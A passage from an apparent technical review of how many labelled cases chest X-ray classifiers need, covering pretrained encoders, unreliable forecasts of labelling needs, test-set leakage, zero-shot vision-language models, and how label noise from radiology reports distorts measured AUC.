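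The two experiments may disagree because their test images came from different kinds of sources. Dunnmon and colleagues tested on images from the same collection as their training images, while the pneumothorax team used an external test. A classifier might stop improving on images from its own collection while more varied training data still improved its results on images from elsewhere. External tests tend to give lower scores. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, which also separated normal from abnormal X-rays, the AUC was 0.98 on internal images and 0.94 on an external dataset. The lower external score leaves more room for improvement, but it does not show that more training images would raise it.

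Good performance on an external test evidently does not always require hundreds of thousands of training images. *Can the generalizability issue of artificial intelligence be overcome* reports a pneumothorax detector trained on only 1,298 X-rays from one Turkish hospital, half of them positive, that reached an AUC of 0.993 at a second hospital. However, the test set had just 50 positive cases, and patients with a confirmed diagnosis may have had mostly conspicuous pneumothoraces.

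The tasks also differ in class balance, which affects the curve. *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning* describes a related set of 50,000 X-rays, 80% of them abnormal, with models tested on the same 533 images. At that rate, 20,000 training images would include 4,000 normal images, the scarcer class. In ChestX-ray14, only 5,302 of 112,120 images carry a pneumothorax label, so 20,000 images drawn at that rate would include about 950 positives. The pneumothorax team would have needed about 85,000 images to get 4,000 positives.

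The labels also came from different sources. Dunnmon and colleagues used labels from a radiologist who had looked at the image, whereas software had extracted the pneumothorax labels from reports. According to Health Imaging's *Why deep learning trained on radiologist-labeled data may be worth added time*, networks trained on ChestX-ray14's report-derived labels did well on images from that collection, but their performance dropped "markedly" on 525 X-rays from a Singapore emergency department.

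External testing may therefore be part of the explanation, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from those of the task, the number of positives and the labels. Researchers could isolate it by scoring every model in the curve on both an internal and an external test set. For a collection of a few thousand examinations, the disagreement matters less than the fact that both curves were still steep at 2,000 images. At that size, Dunnmon and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.84, far below what it later reached.

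### Pretraining on other people's X-rays

*Automated abnormality classification* reports a benefit even from pretraining on everyday photographs, with about 8,500 training X-rays. Pretraining on chest X-rays can reduce the number of labelled cases required much further.

Google researchers reported the best-known example in *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest X-ray Models using Less Data* (2022). They pretrained a network on 821,544 chest X-rays from India and the United States with supervised contrastive learning. The network learns to convert each image into a list of numbers, so that images with the same label get similar lists and images with different labels get dissimilar ones. One of the researchers explained in the Radiological Society of North America article *Advanced AI Expands Possibilities of Chest X-Ray Classification* that this compresses millions of numbers per image into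 a few thousand. A small classifier can then learn a new task from the shorter list.

A classifier pretrained on chest X-rays and then trained on 45 labelled X-rays detected laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis with an AUC of 0.95 in an external test, which was statistically no worse than radiologists. Another, trained on 528 labelled X-rays, predicted severe outcomes of COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.75. The second score was lower despite the larger number of X-rays because the task is harder. Tuberculosis often leaves visible marks on the lungs, while the course of an infection also depends on things that an X-ray does not show. Across the ten tasks tested, chest pretraining reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 688 compared with pretraining on non-medical images.

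The network was pretrained on more than 800,000 other cases before it was trained on the 45 for the final task. A hospital that can download the pretrained model can reasonably count only the 45, but the result doesn't show that 45 X-rays are enough to train a model to detect tuberculosis from scratch. Mozziyar Etemadi, a co-author, told RSNA that the results were not directly applicable in clinics and described them as a step towards building models faster.

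*Few-Shot Cross-Dataset Adaptation for Tuberculosis Detection Using DenseNet* (2026) also found that performance levelled off after about 50 labelled cases per class. Its network had already learned to recognise tuberculosis before it was adapted to a new dataset. Performance may not follow the same curve when a network has to learn a finding for the first time.

### Twenty-one findings and four pretrained networks

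In *How Many Samples to Label for an Application Given a Foundation Model*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) used the power law to estimate how many cases a team should label. They labelled X-rays from MIMIC-CXR for 21 findings using RadGraph annotations, which mark the findings and body parts named in report text. For every positive case, they included five X-rays on which the relevant organ was normal.

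Nechaev and colleagues compared four encoders, the parts of pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. ResNet-50 was trained on everyday photographs, a version of RAD-DINO on medical images alone, and XrayCLIP and XraySigLIP on matching about a million images with text. The researchers kept each encoder's parameters fixed and trained only a final layer. They used 5 to 50 positives in steps of 5, then 100, 250, 500 and 1,000, and repeated each experiment ten times.

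The table gives the AUC they measured with all the training data available for each finding. The number in brackets is how many positive cases they forecast would give an AUC of 0.90, using a power law fitted only to the runs with up to about 50 positive cases.

| Finding | ResNet-50 | RAD-DINO | XrayCLIP | XraySigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary fibrosis (lung scarring) | 0.85 (2,545) | 0.92 (104) | 0.97 (24) | 0.99 (8) |
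| Air around the lung | 0.75 (over 1 million) | 0.85 (over 1 million) | 0.96 (22) | 0.95 (34) |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.65 (over 1 million) | 0.73 (98,922) | 0.77 (5,486) | 0.92 (79) |
| Enlarged heart | 0.63 (over 1 million) | 0.71 (over 1 million) | 0.86 (4,439) | 0.86 (2,365) |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.64 (over 1 million) | 0.58 (over 1 million) | 0.89 (7,071) | 0.81 (67) |
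| Broken collarbone | 0.56 (over 1 million) | 0.69 (over 1 million) | 0.74 (172,000) | 0.73 (over 1 million) |

XraySigLIP reached 0.90 for 12 of the 20 findings with a published result, and ResNet-50 reached it for none of 21. For pneumothorax (air around the lung), XrayCLIP scored 0.96 after training on at most 1,000 positives, about what ResNet-50 achieved with 291,000 images in the pneumothorax experiment. The tasks were not equally hard, though, because Nechaev and colleagues tested on the same collection they trained on and compared positives only with normal organs. In a hospital, the classifier would also have to distinguish pneumothorax from other lung diseases.

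Pretraining on medical images did not always help. RAD-DINO scored below ResNet-50 for atelectasis, fluid in the lungs and spinal deformities. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) found a similar exception when they trained a simple classifier on top of four frozen encoders. I-JEPA, pretrained only on natural images, had an AUC of 0.75 with all 78,468 ChestX-ray14 training images and 0.65 with 1% of them (about 785). The three encoders pretrained on chest scans scored no higher than 0.67 with all the images and 0.60 with 1%.

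The encoders in this comparison differ in more than whether they were pretrained on natural or medical images. I-JEPA's encoder is several times larger than the others, and Mansur and colleagues had to pretrain one of the chest encoders themselves on a smaller dataset. Khan, Husain and colleagues (2026), who developed another of the chest encoders in *RadJEPA*, found that it beat I-JEPA at generating reports for the Indiana X-rays. A team with a small dataset should therefore try several encoders on its own task before choosing one.

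### Why the forecasts are fragile

Nechaev and colleagues sometimes forecast a need for more than a million positive cases, although MIMIC-CXR contains only 227,835 reports. Such a large number means the fitted curve has almost flattened below 0.90. It should not guide a labelling budget, because a tiny change in the curve would produce a very different number. The table shows this for curves with b and c both fixed at 0.5.

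| Fitted ceiling | Positives needed for an AUC of 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 0.94 | 156 |
| 0.92 | 625 |
| 0.91 | 2,500 |
| 0.901 | 250,000 |
| 0.90 or lower | No number is enough |

The experiment's test sets were too small to measure the ceiling this finely. A finding with 1,000 training positives would have about 125 positives in the test set, which gives a standard error of about 0.02 at an AUC of 0.90. All ten repeats used the same test set, so averaging them did not remove this error. If the true ceiling were 0.92, an error of that size could change the forecast from 625 cases to 156, or yield no forecast.

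Nechaev and colleagues also restricted the ceiling to values between 0.8 and 1. This prevents absurd curves, but it assumes that every finding can be learned to an AUC of at least 0.8. The best AUC they measured for a broken collarbone was 0.74, and the fitted curve still had to climb towards 0.8 or higher. The true ceiling could be lower if the fracture is often invisible on a chest X-ray or if the reports often omit it.

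The power-law forecast for atelectasis was almost certainly wrong. Based on the small runs with XraySigLIP, it predicted an AUC of 0.90 with 67 positives, but the AUC with all available data was only 0.81, and MIMIC-CXR is unlikely to have had fewer than 67 positives for such a common finding. For a dilated oesophagus, the power law predicted an AUC of 0.90 with 161 positives and the measured AUC was 0.82, but this finding is rarer and the dataset may have had fewer than 161 positives.

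Nechaev and colleagues conclude that 50 to 100 positive cases are enough to predict final performance, and often to achieve it. They base this on the error in the predicted AUC, which fell quickly up to about 50 to 100 cases and little after that. Even when the predicted AUC is reasonably good, the predicted number of cases needed to reach it can be useless, because where the curve is flat, a small difference in AUC corresponds to a huge difference in cases. A team can therefore use a small pilot to learn that a finding is hard to classify, but not to decide whether to label 500 cases or 5,000.

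The choice of formula adds more uncertainty, because two formulas can fit the same points between 5 and 50 cases and still give very different predictions for 5,000. The tuberculosis experiment used an exponential curve, a(1 − e^(−bk)), where k is the number of cases per class. Each added case closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the maximum, a, so the curve flattens much sooner than a power law does. Nechaev and colleagues also tried an exponential but found that the power law fitted better.

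The training settings may also have affected the curves. Five positive and 25 normal images fit into one batch, so the software made only one very small adjustment to the final layer per pass through the data. With more cases, it made more adjustments per pass. Some of the measured improvement may have come from these extra adjustments rather than from a greater variety of patients.

### Test images the network has already seen

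Many pretrained networks may already have been trained on the test images, as was the image classifier that Cheng and colleagues used. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) checked the model cards (developers' descriptions of their models) for a range of public encoders. The cards for RAD-DINO and Google's MedGemma list MIMIC-CXR. RAD-DINO's card also lists CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, so it may have been trained on images from any of the best-known large collections.

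How much this matters depends on the network's training data. RAD-DINO was trained on images without reports or labels, so it may represent a test image unusually well if it was trained on that image, but it was not given the image's label. A network trained to match images with reports may have been trained on the test image together with the text from which the researchers took its label. Its score could then reflect a memorized report, and the learning curve would look flatter and higher than it would for new patients.

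Nechaev and colleagues point out that none of their chest encoders trained on the structured labels for the findings. This rules out the most direct form of leakage, but the encoders may still have been pretrained on the test images or their reports. The paper does not say whether the image-text pairs used to train XrayCLIP and XraySigLIP exclude the MIMIC-CXR patients in the test sets. Those two encoders had by far the best results, so this uncertainty affects the study's main finding.

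When a finding had too few normal images for comparison, Nechaev and colleagues duplicated some of them before splitting the data, so copies of the same image could end up in both the training and test sets. They balanced the split by class but do not mention keeping each patient's examinations in the same set, and many MIMIC-CXR patients have several.

Overlap between pretraining and test images does not guarantee a high score. RadJEPA's pretraining data included all 112,120 ChestX-ray14 images, including those Mansur and colleagues used for testing, and I-JEPA still beat it. But researchers cannot assume that overlap is harmless, and they can avoid it in two ways. Khan and colleagues held some MIMIC-CXR patients out of pretraining for testing. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used TAIX-Ray, a set of 50,000 bedside X-rays released after every public model in their study.

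### Current models with no labelled cases

Vision-language models, which take an image and a question in words, may work without any training cases, which researchers call zero-shot use. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, Erickson and Salehi (2026) tested five such models in November 2026. All five were good at finding abnormalities in the text of reports, with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99, but they did worse on images. On 100 chest CT scans, the average AUC over 18 findings was 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B, a general model, and 0.75 for Clef 27B, a version adapted to choose among fixed answers.

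The models' yes-or-no answers were often much worse than their rankings. Qwen answered yes to 88% of the questions about CT findings, although only 17% of the findings were present. On X-rays showing tubes and catheters, Clef had an AUC of 0.81 but answered yes to only 3% of the questions, when the correct answer was yes for 13%. Even if every yes was correct, Clef missed about three-quarters of the positives. Erickson and Salehi conclude that rare findings need their own thresholds and that users have to calibrate the probabilities on local data. They also note that the X-rays with tubes come from a public competition and may have been in the models' pretraining data.

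*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with a much simpler system, which put one small classifier per finding on top of a frozen RAD-DINO encoder. On 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, the simple system had the highest balanced accuracy, at 68.5%. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes every time. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. RAD-DINO and MedGemma fell short of the radiologists even though both were pretrained on MIMIC-CXR, the collection the X-rays came from.

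These models had downloadable weights, and the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, did worse on mammograms than specialised models, though the test procedures were not identical. The three studies show that vision-language models need some local data, but none adapted such a model with a few dozen labelled cases, so they don't show how much a small dataset would improve one.

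### What pretraining leaves to do

A classifier built on a good pretrained encoder doesn't have to learn most visual features, such as the outline of the heart or the texture of the lungs, from the local dataset, so more cases can be used for testing. In the earlier example of a finding with 119 positives in the Indiana collection, training on only 50 of them would leave 69 for the test set instead of 24. At an AUC of 0.85, the 95% confidence interval would narrow from 0.75–0.95 to about 0.79–0.91.

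Pretraining can also reduce the number of labels a hospital needs when it replaces one encoder with another. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 4,096 unlabeled X-rays to fit a linear formula that converts one encoder's output into another's. Classifiers for 14 findings kept 98.7% of their AUC on average after the switch.

Choosing a threshold still requires positive cases. Suppose a team has 20 and wants to catch 90% of patients with the finding. It sets the threshold at the third-lowest of the 20 scores, which flags 18 of them. The threshold then depends on a few unusual patients with the lowest scores. For new patients from the same hospital, the true sensitivity at that threshold could easily be anywhere from 68% to 97%, however good the encoder is.

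Rare findings remain hard to collect. Pretraining can reduce the number needed for training, but the test still needs patients who have the condition.

A pretrained model also needs testing at the hospital that will use it. Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, continued the pretraining of two chest X-ray encoders on images and reports from the Mayo Clinic. On some tasks, 30,000 local images were enough to outperform the publicly released versions. That is still more than seven times the number of patients in the Indiana collection. The team also used labels for about 1.5 million X-rays to train the classifiers afterwards. The improvement suggests that the released encoders, although pretrained on hundreds of thousands of X-rays from elsewhere, had not captured everything useful in the Mayo images.

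## Comparing labels taken from reports with the images themselves

More cases and better pretraining help a classifier reproduce its labels, which in many of these experiments came from reports. A label taken from a report can fail to match the image for two reasons. The radiologist may have left out or hedged a visible finding (a reporting gap), or the person or program that converted the report into a yes-or-no label may have misread it (an extraction error). Reading the reports more accurately reduces extraction errors but cannot recover a finding that the radiologist never wrote down.

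### What makes a report hard to label

Zhang, Vasudev and colleagues (2026), in *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models*, reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report on a patient with a history of lung cancer. One sentence begins "No new focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax" (consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air). A program that only matches words would record all three findings as present. A program that also recognises "no" would record them as absent, but this could still be wrong, because a patient with no new effusion may have an old one.

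In the same report, the radiologist writes that there "may be" mild congestion of the blood vessels in the lungs and calls the heart "borderline enlarged." The labeller's rule for uncertainty determines whether each finding is labelled present or absent. The radiologist also notes "again" that the right side of the diaphragm sits too high, a long-standing change. Zhang and colleagues' rules count a possible finding as disease but exclude historical abnormalities. An image classifier has trouble learning that exclusion because it receives only the current X-ray, where an old abnormality can look like a new one.

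Radiologists mostly record what is relevant to the reason for the scan, according to *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019). They often omit catheters, surgical staples, findings that have not changed since the last scan, and signs of ageing such as arthritis of the spine. These omissions are reasonable in a document written for the patient's doctor, but they cause label errors when a researcher counts every unmentioned finding as absent.

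### How labelling programs work

The labels in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR come from a rule-based program, the CheXpert labeller. *German CheXpert Chest X-Ray Radiology Report Labeler* (Wollek, Hyska and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to German. The German version first searches the report for phrases on a list for each finding. It then checks a fixed number of words on either side of each match for signs of negation or doubt. Finally, it marks the finding positive if any mention is positive, or uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain. It needed extra lists for phrases such as "Herz normal groß" (heart of normal size), which rules out an enlarged heart without using a negative word.

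Researchers usually score such programs by precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, and recall, the share of correct labels that the program finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. On 900 test reports, Wollek and colleagues' program had an F1 of 0.995 for finding mentions of pneumothorax and 0.98 for recognising when the radiologist said there was none. It scored only 0.35 for recognising doubt about pneumothorax, but just 11 reports expressed any.

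Uncertainty was far more common for an enlarged heart. A trainee radiologist who labelled the same reports by hand marked it as present in 166 and uncertain in 338. Counting the uncertain reports as positive would roughly triple the number of positive cases. Whether to do so depends on what the researcher wants the label to mean, so better software cannot settle it.

Demner-Fushman and colleagues tested two older programs on the Indiana reports. They compared the output with their hand-assigned codes, plus any further terms from the programs that the coders judged correct. The Medical Text Indexer, which the National Library of Medicine built for journal articles, took no account of negation. Of the 11,923 terms it assigned, 8,478 were wrong, giving a macro-averaged precision of 28.9% and recall of 28.7%. The other program, SGindexer, skipped negated terms and reached 73.3% precision and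 40.5% recall. (Macro-averaged here means that every assigned term counts equally.)

Some mistakes did not involve negation. Radiologists write "bronchovascular crowding" when airways and blood vessels are too close together. SGindexer had no entry for this term in its vocabulary, so it suggested "crowding," which the vocabulary lists as a social behaviour and a dental problem.

The reference labels for this test came from the reports, so the test measured only extraction errors. A program with perfect scores could still produce labels that don't match the X-rays.

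### One thousand X-rays read twice

Olatunji and colleagues measured the reporting gap directly by selecting 1,000 chest X-ray examinations, most of them with at least one abnormal finding in the report. One group of radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports, and another labelled the reports without seeing the images. This table shows how well the report labels matched the image labels, which serve as the reference.

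| Finding | Positive on image | Positive in report | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 728 | 683 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Enlarged heart | 121 | 37 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Consolidation | 143 | 257 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Foreign body or medical device | 186 | 81 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

The errors differ by finding. When a report mentioned a device, the device was almost always there, but more than half of the devices on the images were missing from the report labels, as expected if reports omit unimportant findings. The reports produced too many positive labels for consolidation, and the image readers found no consolidation in nearly two-thirds of those cases. The report readers identified only about 13 of the 121 cases of an enlarged heart.

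The row for any abnormality has the highest F1 but is arguably the worst result. The two groups disagreed on 433 of the 1,000 examinations: 239 were abnormal only on the image and 194 only in the report. The report readers found an abnormality in 67% of the examinations with an abnormal image and in 71% of those with a normal one, so the report label gave almost no information about the image label. The F1 reached 0.69 only because abnormal images were so common in this set that calling every examination abnormal would have scored 0.84.

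Olatunji and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the disagreements to radiologists leaving out findings that did not affect care. That explains findings missing from reports, but not the 194 examinations in which the report was abnormal and the image normal. Two expert radiologists reviewed selected disagreements and also found borderline cases, unusual anatomy, poor patient positioning and a few outright errors.

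The image readers were not always right either. They worked without the patient's history, which the radiologist who wrote the report would normally have had. Olatunji and colleagues chose a deliberately challenging set, so these rates should not be applied to a typical hospital or to the Indiana collection. They show how much labels from reports can differ from labels from images, even when radiologists read the reports.

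The team also ran the CheXpert labeller on the reports and compared it with the report readers.

| Finding | Positive according to program | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 726 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Enlarged heart | 240 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Consolidation | 291 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Foreign body or medical device | 131 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

From these results, Olatunji and colleagues conclude that the program's findings represent 55.6% of the findings on the images. They calculated this figure by multiplying 0.67, the report readers' recall for any abnormality, by 0.83, the program's F1 against the report readers. Multiplying a recall by an F1 does not give a meaningful proportion. Multiplying two recalls would not be valid either, because the program may be right about an image when the report readers are wrong. For example, the program recorded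 an enlarged heart in 240 reports and the report readers did so in only 37, while the image readers found 121. Some of the program's positives that were counted as false may well have been enlarged hearts. Only a direct comparison of the program's labels with the image labels could settle this.

### What wrong labels do to the AUC

Suppose a classifier detects consolidation with a true AUC of 0.90, and researchers test it against report-derived labels like those in Olatunji and colleagues' set. A standard formula gives the AUC they should expect to measure. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, write it as:

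Measured AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2

Here α is the share of report-positive cases that do not have the finding, and β is the share of report-negative cases that do. For consolidation, α is one minus the precision, or 0.64. The reports missed about 53 of the 143 cases, and 743 examinations were report-negative, so β is 53/743, or 0.07.

The formula follows from the definition of the AUC. Drawing one report-positive and one report-negative case gives one of four combinations, depending on whether each case really has consolidation.

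| Consolidation in report-positive case | Consolidation in report-negative case | Share of pairs | Chance that report-positive case scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.36 × 0.93 = 0.335 | 0.90 |
| No | Yes | 0.64 × 0.07 = 0.045 | 0.10 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.36 × 0.07 = 0.025 | 0.50 |
| No | No | 0.64 × 0.93 = 0.595 | 0.50 |

Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives an AUC of 0.62. In more than 60% of the pairs, both patients have the same true state, and on those pairs even an excellent classifier can do no better than chance. A perfect classifier would score below 0.65. With the error rates for medical devices, where α is only 0.02 and β is 0.12, a true AUC of 0.90 would be measured as about 0.85.

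*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) derives the same relation from the share of true positives in each labelled group. Researchers who know the two shares can also use the relation to estimate the true AUC from the measured one, but the correction magnifies sampling error. For consolidation, 1 − α − β is 0.29, so an uncertainty of ±0.03 in the measured AUC becomes about ±0.10 in the corrected one, before allowing for any uncertainty in α and β.

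Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between classifiers. True AUCs of 0.90 and 0.85 would be measured as about 0.62 and 0.60. A study needs roughly 12 times as many test cases to detect a gap that has shrunk to 29% of its size.

### Which patients get the wrong labels

The formula assumes class-conditional noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the patient has the finding. Every patient with consolidation would have the same 37% chance of a negative label, whether the consolidation filled half a lung or was barely visible, and every patient without it would have the same 19% chance of a positive label. The calculation can therefore use the true AUC of 0.90 for mislabelled patients as well as correctly labelled ones.

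Real labelling mistakes tend to cluster in borderline cases. A radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow writes a vague report, and the classifier may also give the image an intermediate score. Patients with consolidation whose reports miss it therefore tend to score lower than other patients with consolidation, and patients wrongly labelled positive tend to score higher than others without it. As a result, the classifier agrees with the wrong labels more often than the formula predicts.

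In an extreme case, the reports would miss exactly the consolidations that the classifier scores lowest and wrongly record consolidation in exactly the clear lungs that it scores highest. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the measured AUC would be about 0.99, compared with a true AUC of 0.90. The precision and recall would be the same as before.

When radiologists leave out unimportant findings, the measured AUC can instead fall below the formula's prediction. For example, an old, unchanged effusion may be large and obvious on the image, so the classifier scores it high, but the radiologist may not mention it. A team that knows only the overall precision and recall of its labels therefore cannot tell how far its AUC is off, or in which direction.

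Labeling errors do less harm to training when they fall mostly on borderline cases. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) studied a model in which the chance of a wrong label is highest for the most ambiguous cases and falls as cases become clearer. They proved that under this model, and some further conditions on the error rates, ranking patients by their probability of a positive noisy label gives the same order as ranking them by their probability of having the finding. A method that learns to rank well by the noisy labels will therefore also rank well by the true ones, but this requires a large dataset. The model does not fit obvious effusions that reports leave out, because the clearest cases can then have the highest error rate.

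### Why noise costs more in a small dataset

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains the effect of wrong labels using the simplest kind of noise, in which every label has the same chance η of being wrong. A classifier with a true error rate R disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + R(1 − 2η). If 30% of labels are wrong, classifiers with true error rates of 10% and 20% disagree with the labels 34% and 38% of the time. The better classifier still has the lower disagreement rate, but the difference shrinks from ten percentage points to four. Because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of cases, detecting the smaller difference takes about six times as many cases, or (10/4)².

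The same factor appears in the theorem Diochnos presents. To find a classifier with an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have this many training cases:

m = 2 ln(2H/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²]

H is the number of candidate classifiers, one of which must be perfect on clean labels. When the number of candidates is unlimited, as with a neural network, another measure of their variety replaces the term containing H, but the penalty for noise remains.

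Report-derived labels usually have two different error rates. For consolidation, the chance that a positive image is labeled negative (r₁) is 0.37, and the chance that a negative image is labeled positive (r₀) is 0.19. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) derives an upper bound on the error that depends on n(1 − r₀ − r₁)², where n is the number of labels, and on a modest factor that also varies with the error rates. Ignoring that factor, 4,000 report-derived labels are worth about as much as 4,000 × 0.44², or about 770, correct ones by this measure.

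Van Rooyen and Williamson also prove a lower bound, which limits how well any learning method can do. Its penalty for noise is milder, with an effective sample size of n(1 − r₀ − r₁), so 4,000 noisy labels are equivalent to 1,760 clean ones. Both bounds describe worst cases under class-conditional noise, so neither predicts how a particular network will perform. Together they suggest that noise reduces the dataset's effective size by between half and four-fifths.

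Such a loss matters less for a large dataset because its learning curve has nearly flattened. In the earlier power-law example, with a ceiling of 0.92 and both b and c equal to 0.5, cutting 40,000 cases to a fifth lowers the AUC by about 0.003, while cutting 400 cases to a fifth lowers it by about 0.03. A large hospital can also compensate by labelling more reports, but a team using the Indiana collection has no more to label.

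### Language models as labellers

Large language models handle negation and unusual wording much better than word lists. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, since superseded, detailed instructions for labelling MIMIC-CXR reports as diseased or not. A radiologist independently labelled 210 of the same reports and agreed with GPT-4o on 195, or 92.9%. The model missed 12 of the 126 reports that the radiologist called diseased and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 84 as diseased. By the n(1 − r₀ − r₁)² measure, errors at those rates reduce the effective number of labels by about a quarter.

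The radiologist's reference labels also came from the reports, so the 92.9% reflects only extraction errors. Zhang and colleagues then used GPT-4o's labels to train image classifiers on about 1,470 examinations and test them on about 420. The best network had an average AUC of 0.83 over five runs. Because the test labels also came from GPT-4o, this AUC measures how well the network agrees with GPT-4o's reading of the reports, and its agreement with what the images show could be higher or lower.

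In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development*, Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label German reports of collarbone, elbow and thumb X-rays. The model marked each of 25 to 29 findings per report as true, false or uncertain. A medical student, supervised by a radiologist, checked the labels in the test sets against the reports and found that 60,618 of 61,488 (98.6%) were correct. Because each report had so many labels, 14% to 29% of the reports still had at least one mistake, depending on the hospital and body part.

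GPT-4o still had trouble with hedging, detecting the uncertainty in only 147 of the 238 test reports where the checkers found uncertain labels. Kreutzer and colleagues also trained one set of classifiers with uncertain labels counted as positive and another with them counted as negative. The AUCs did not differ significantly, and on the elbow X-rays both sets averaged 0.80. They conclude that uncertainty in the reports did not influence performance, but only about 0.5% of the labels used to develop the classifiers were uncertain, so the experiment had little chance of showing an effect. It gives little guidance on enlarged hearts in Wollek and colleagues' reports, where uncertain labels outnumbered positive ones by two to one.

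Newer models should make fewer extraction errors, since the ones Erickson and Salehi tested were good at finding abnormalities in report text. As extraction errors shrink, the gap between what images show and what reports mention accounts for a larger share of the remaining label noise. Even a language model that made no extraction errors would miss most of the medical devices in Olatunji and colleagues' set, because the radiologists had not mentioned them.

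### Training a report classifier on a few hundred reports

A hospital that cannot send its reports to an outside company can train its own labelling program with surprisingly few labelled reports. Lamare, Olatunji and Yao (2020), in *On the diminishing return of labeling clinical reports*, had experts label 38,200 chest X-ray reports for ten findings. They trained four kinds of network on increasingly large subsets of about 30,000 of these reports and tested each network on the same held-out reports, including 1,862 from Indiana. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and, like the AUC, has a maximum of 1.

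| Share of training reports | Number of reports | BioBERT, Indiana test | Small convolutional network, Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 2% | About 600 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 20% | About 6,000 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 100% | About 30,000 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

BioBERT, a language model pretrained on biomedical text, needed about 600 labelled reports to reach 0.90, while the convolutional network, which had no pretraining, needed thousands. Lamare and colleagues attribute the quick learning to the limited vocabulary and repetitive phrasing of radiology reports. They warn that small training sets gave poor results for several findings, including pneumothorax, fractures and lung lesions.

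The repetitive phrasing may also have inflated the scores. Lamare and colleagues randomly divided the Indiana reports between training and testing, and many of those reports are word-for-word duplicates. Some test reports probably had exact copies in the training set, especially when the training set was large. The result for 600 reports is less likely to be inflated in this way because only about 34 of them would have come from Indiana.

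These numbers apply to reading reports. They do not show that 600 labelled images would be enough to train an image classifier, because effusions vary far more in how they look on X-rays than in how radiologists describe them.

### Training despite the noise

Some training methods tolerate wrong labels better than others. The usual penalty for a positive case is −log *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of the finding, and it has no upper limit. If the network correctly gives a clear lung a 1% probability of consolidation but the label is wrongly positive, the penalty is 4.6, and that one case has a large influence on the parameters. Charoenphakdee and colleagues recommend symmetric penalties, for which the penalties under a positive and a negative label always add up to the same number. An example is 1 − *p* for a positive case and *p* for a negative one, which gives the mislabelled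 lung a penalty of only 0.99.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that with a symmetric penalty, the classifier that ranks cases best by the noisy labels also ranks them best by the true labels, even when the error rates are unknown. In their experiments, symmetric penalties significantly outperformed many common alternatives. However, the network's output no longer estimates the probability of disease, and the proof assumes class-conditional noise and unlimited data.

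*Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reviews 60 medical studies of label noise published between 2016 and 2023. Many of the studies used the training penalty to identify suspect labels, because a case that keeps a high penalty may be mislabelled. The software can then give that case less weight, remove it or replace its label. Other methods, called curriculum learning, begin with easy cases and add harder ones later. Wei and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest options, such as robust penalties, weighting and curriculum learning.

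Weighting is riskier for rare findings because an unusual but correctly labelled positive case can have the same high penalty as a mislabelled one, and a dataset with 119 positives has few unusual examples to lose. About a third of the reviewed studies also tested their methods by adding artificial errors to the labels. If those errors are random, the tests do not show whether a method works when radiologists regularly leave out the same kinds of findings. A network trained on such reports can learn the omission as if it were part of the definition of the disease.

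### Labelling from the images

Wollek and colleagues found that a network detected pneumothorax better when its training labels were based on the images rather than the reports. They trained the same network twice on 4,507 chest X-rays, once with image-based labels and once with labels that their program extracted from the reports. On 1,267 test images with image-based labels, the AUC was 0.934 after training on the image-based labels and 0.858 after training on the report labels. A network trained on ChestX-ray14, whose labels also come from reports, had an AUC of 0.728.

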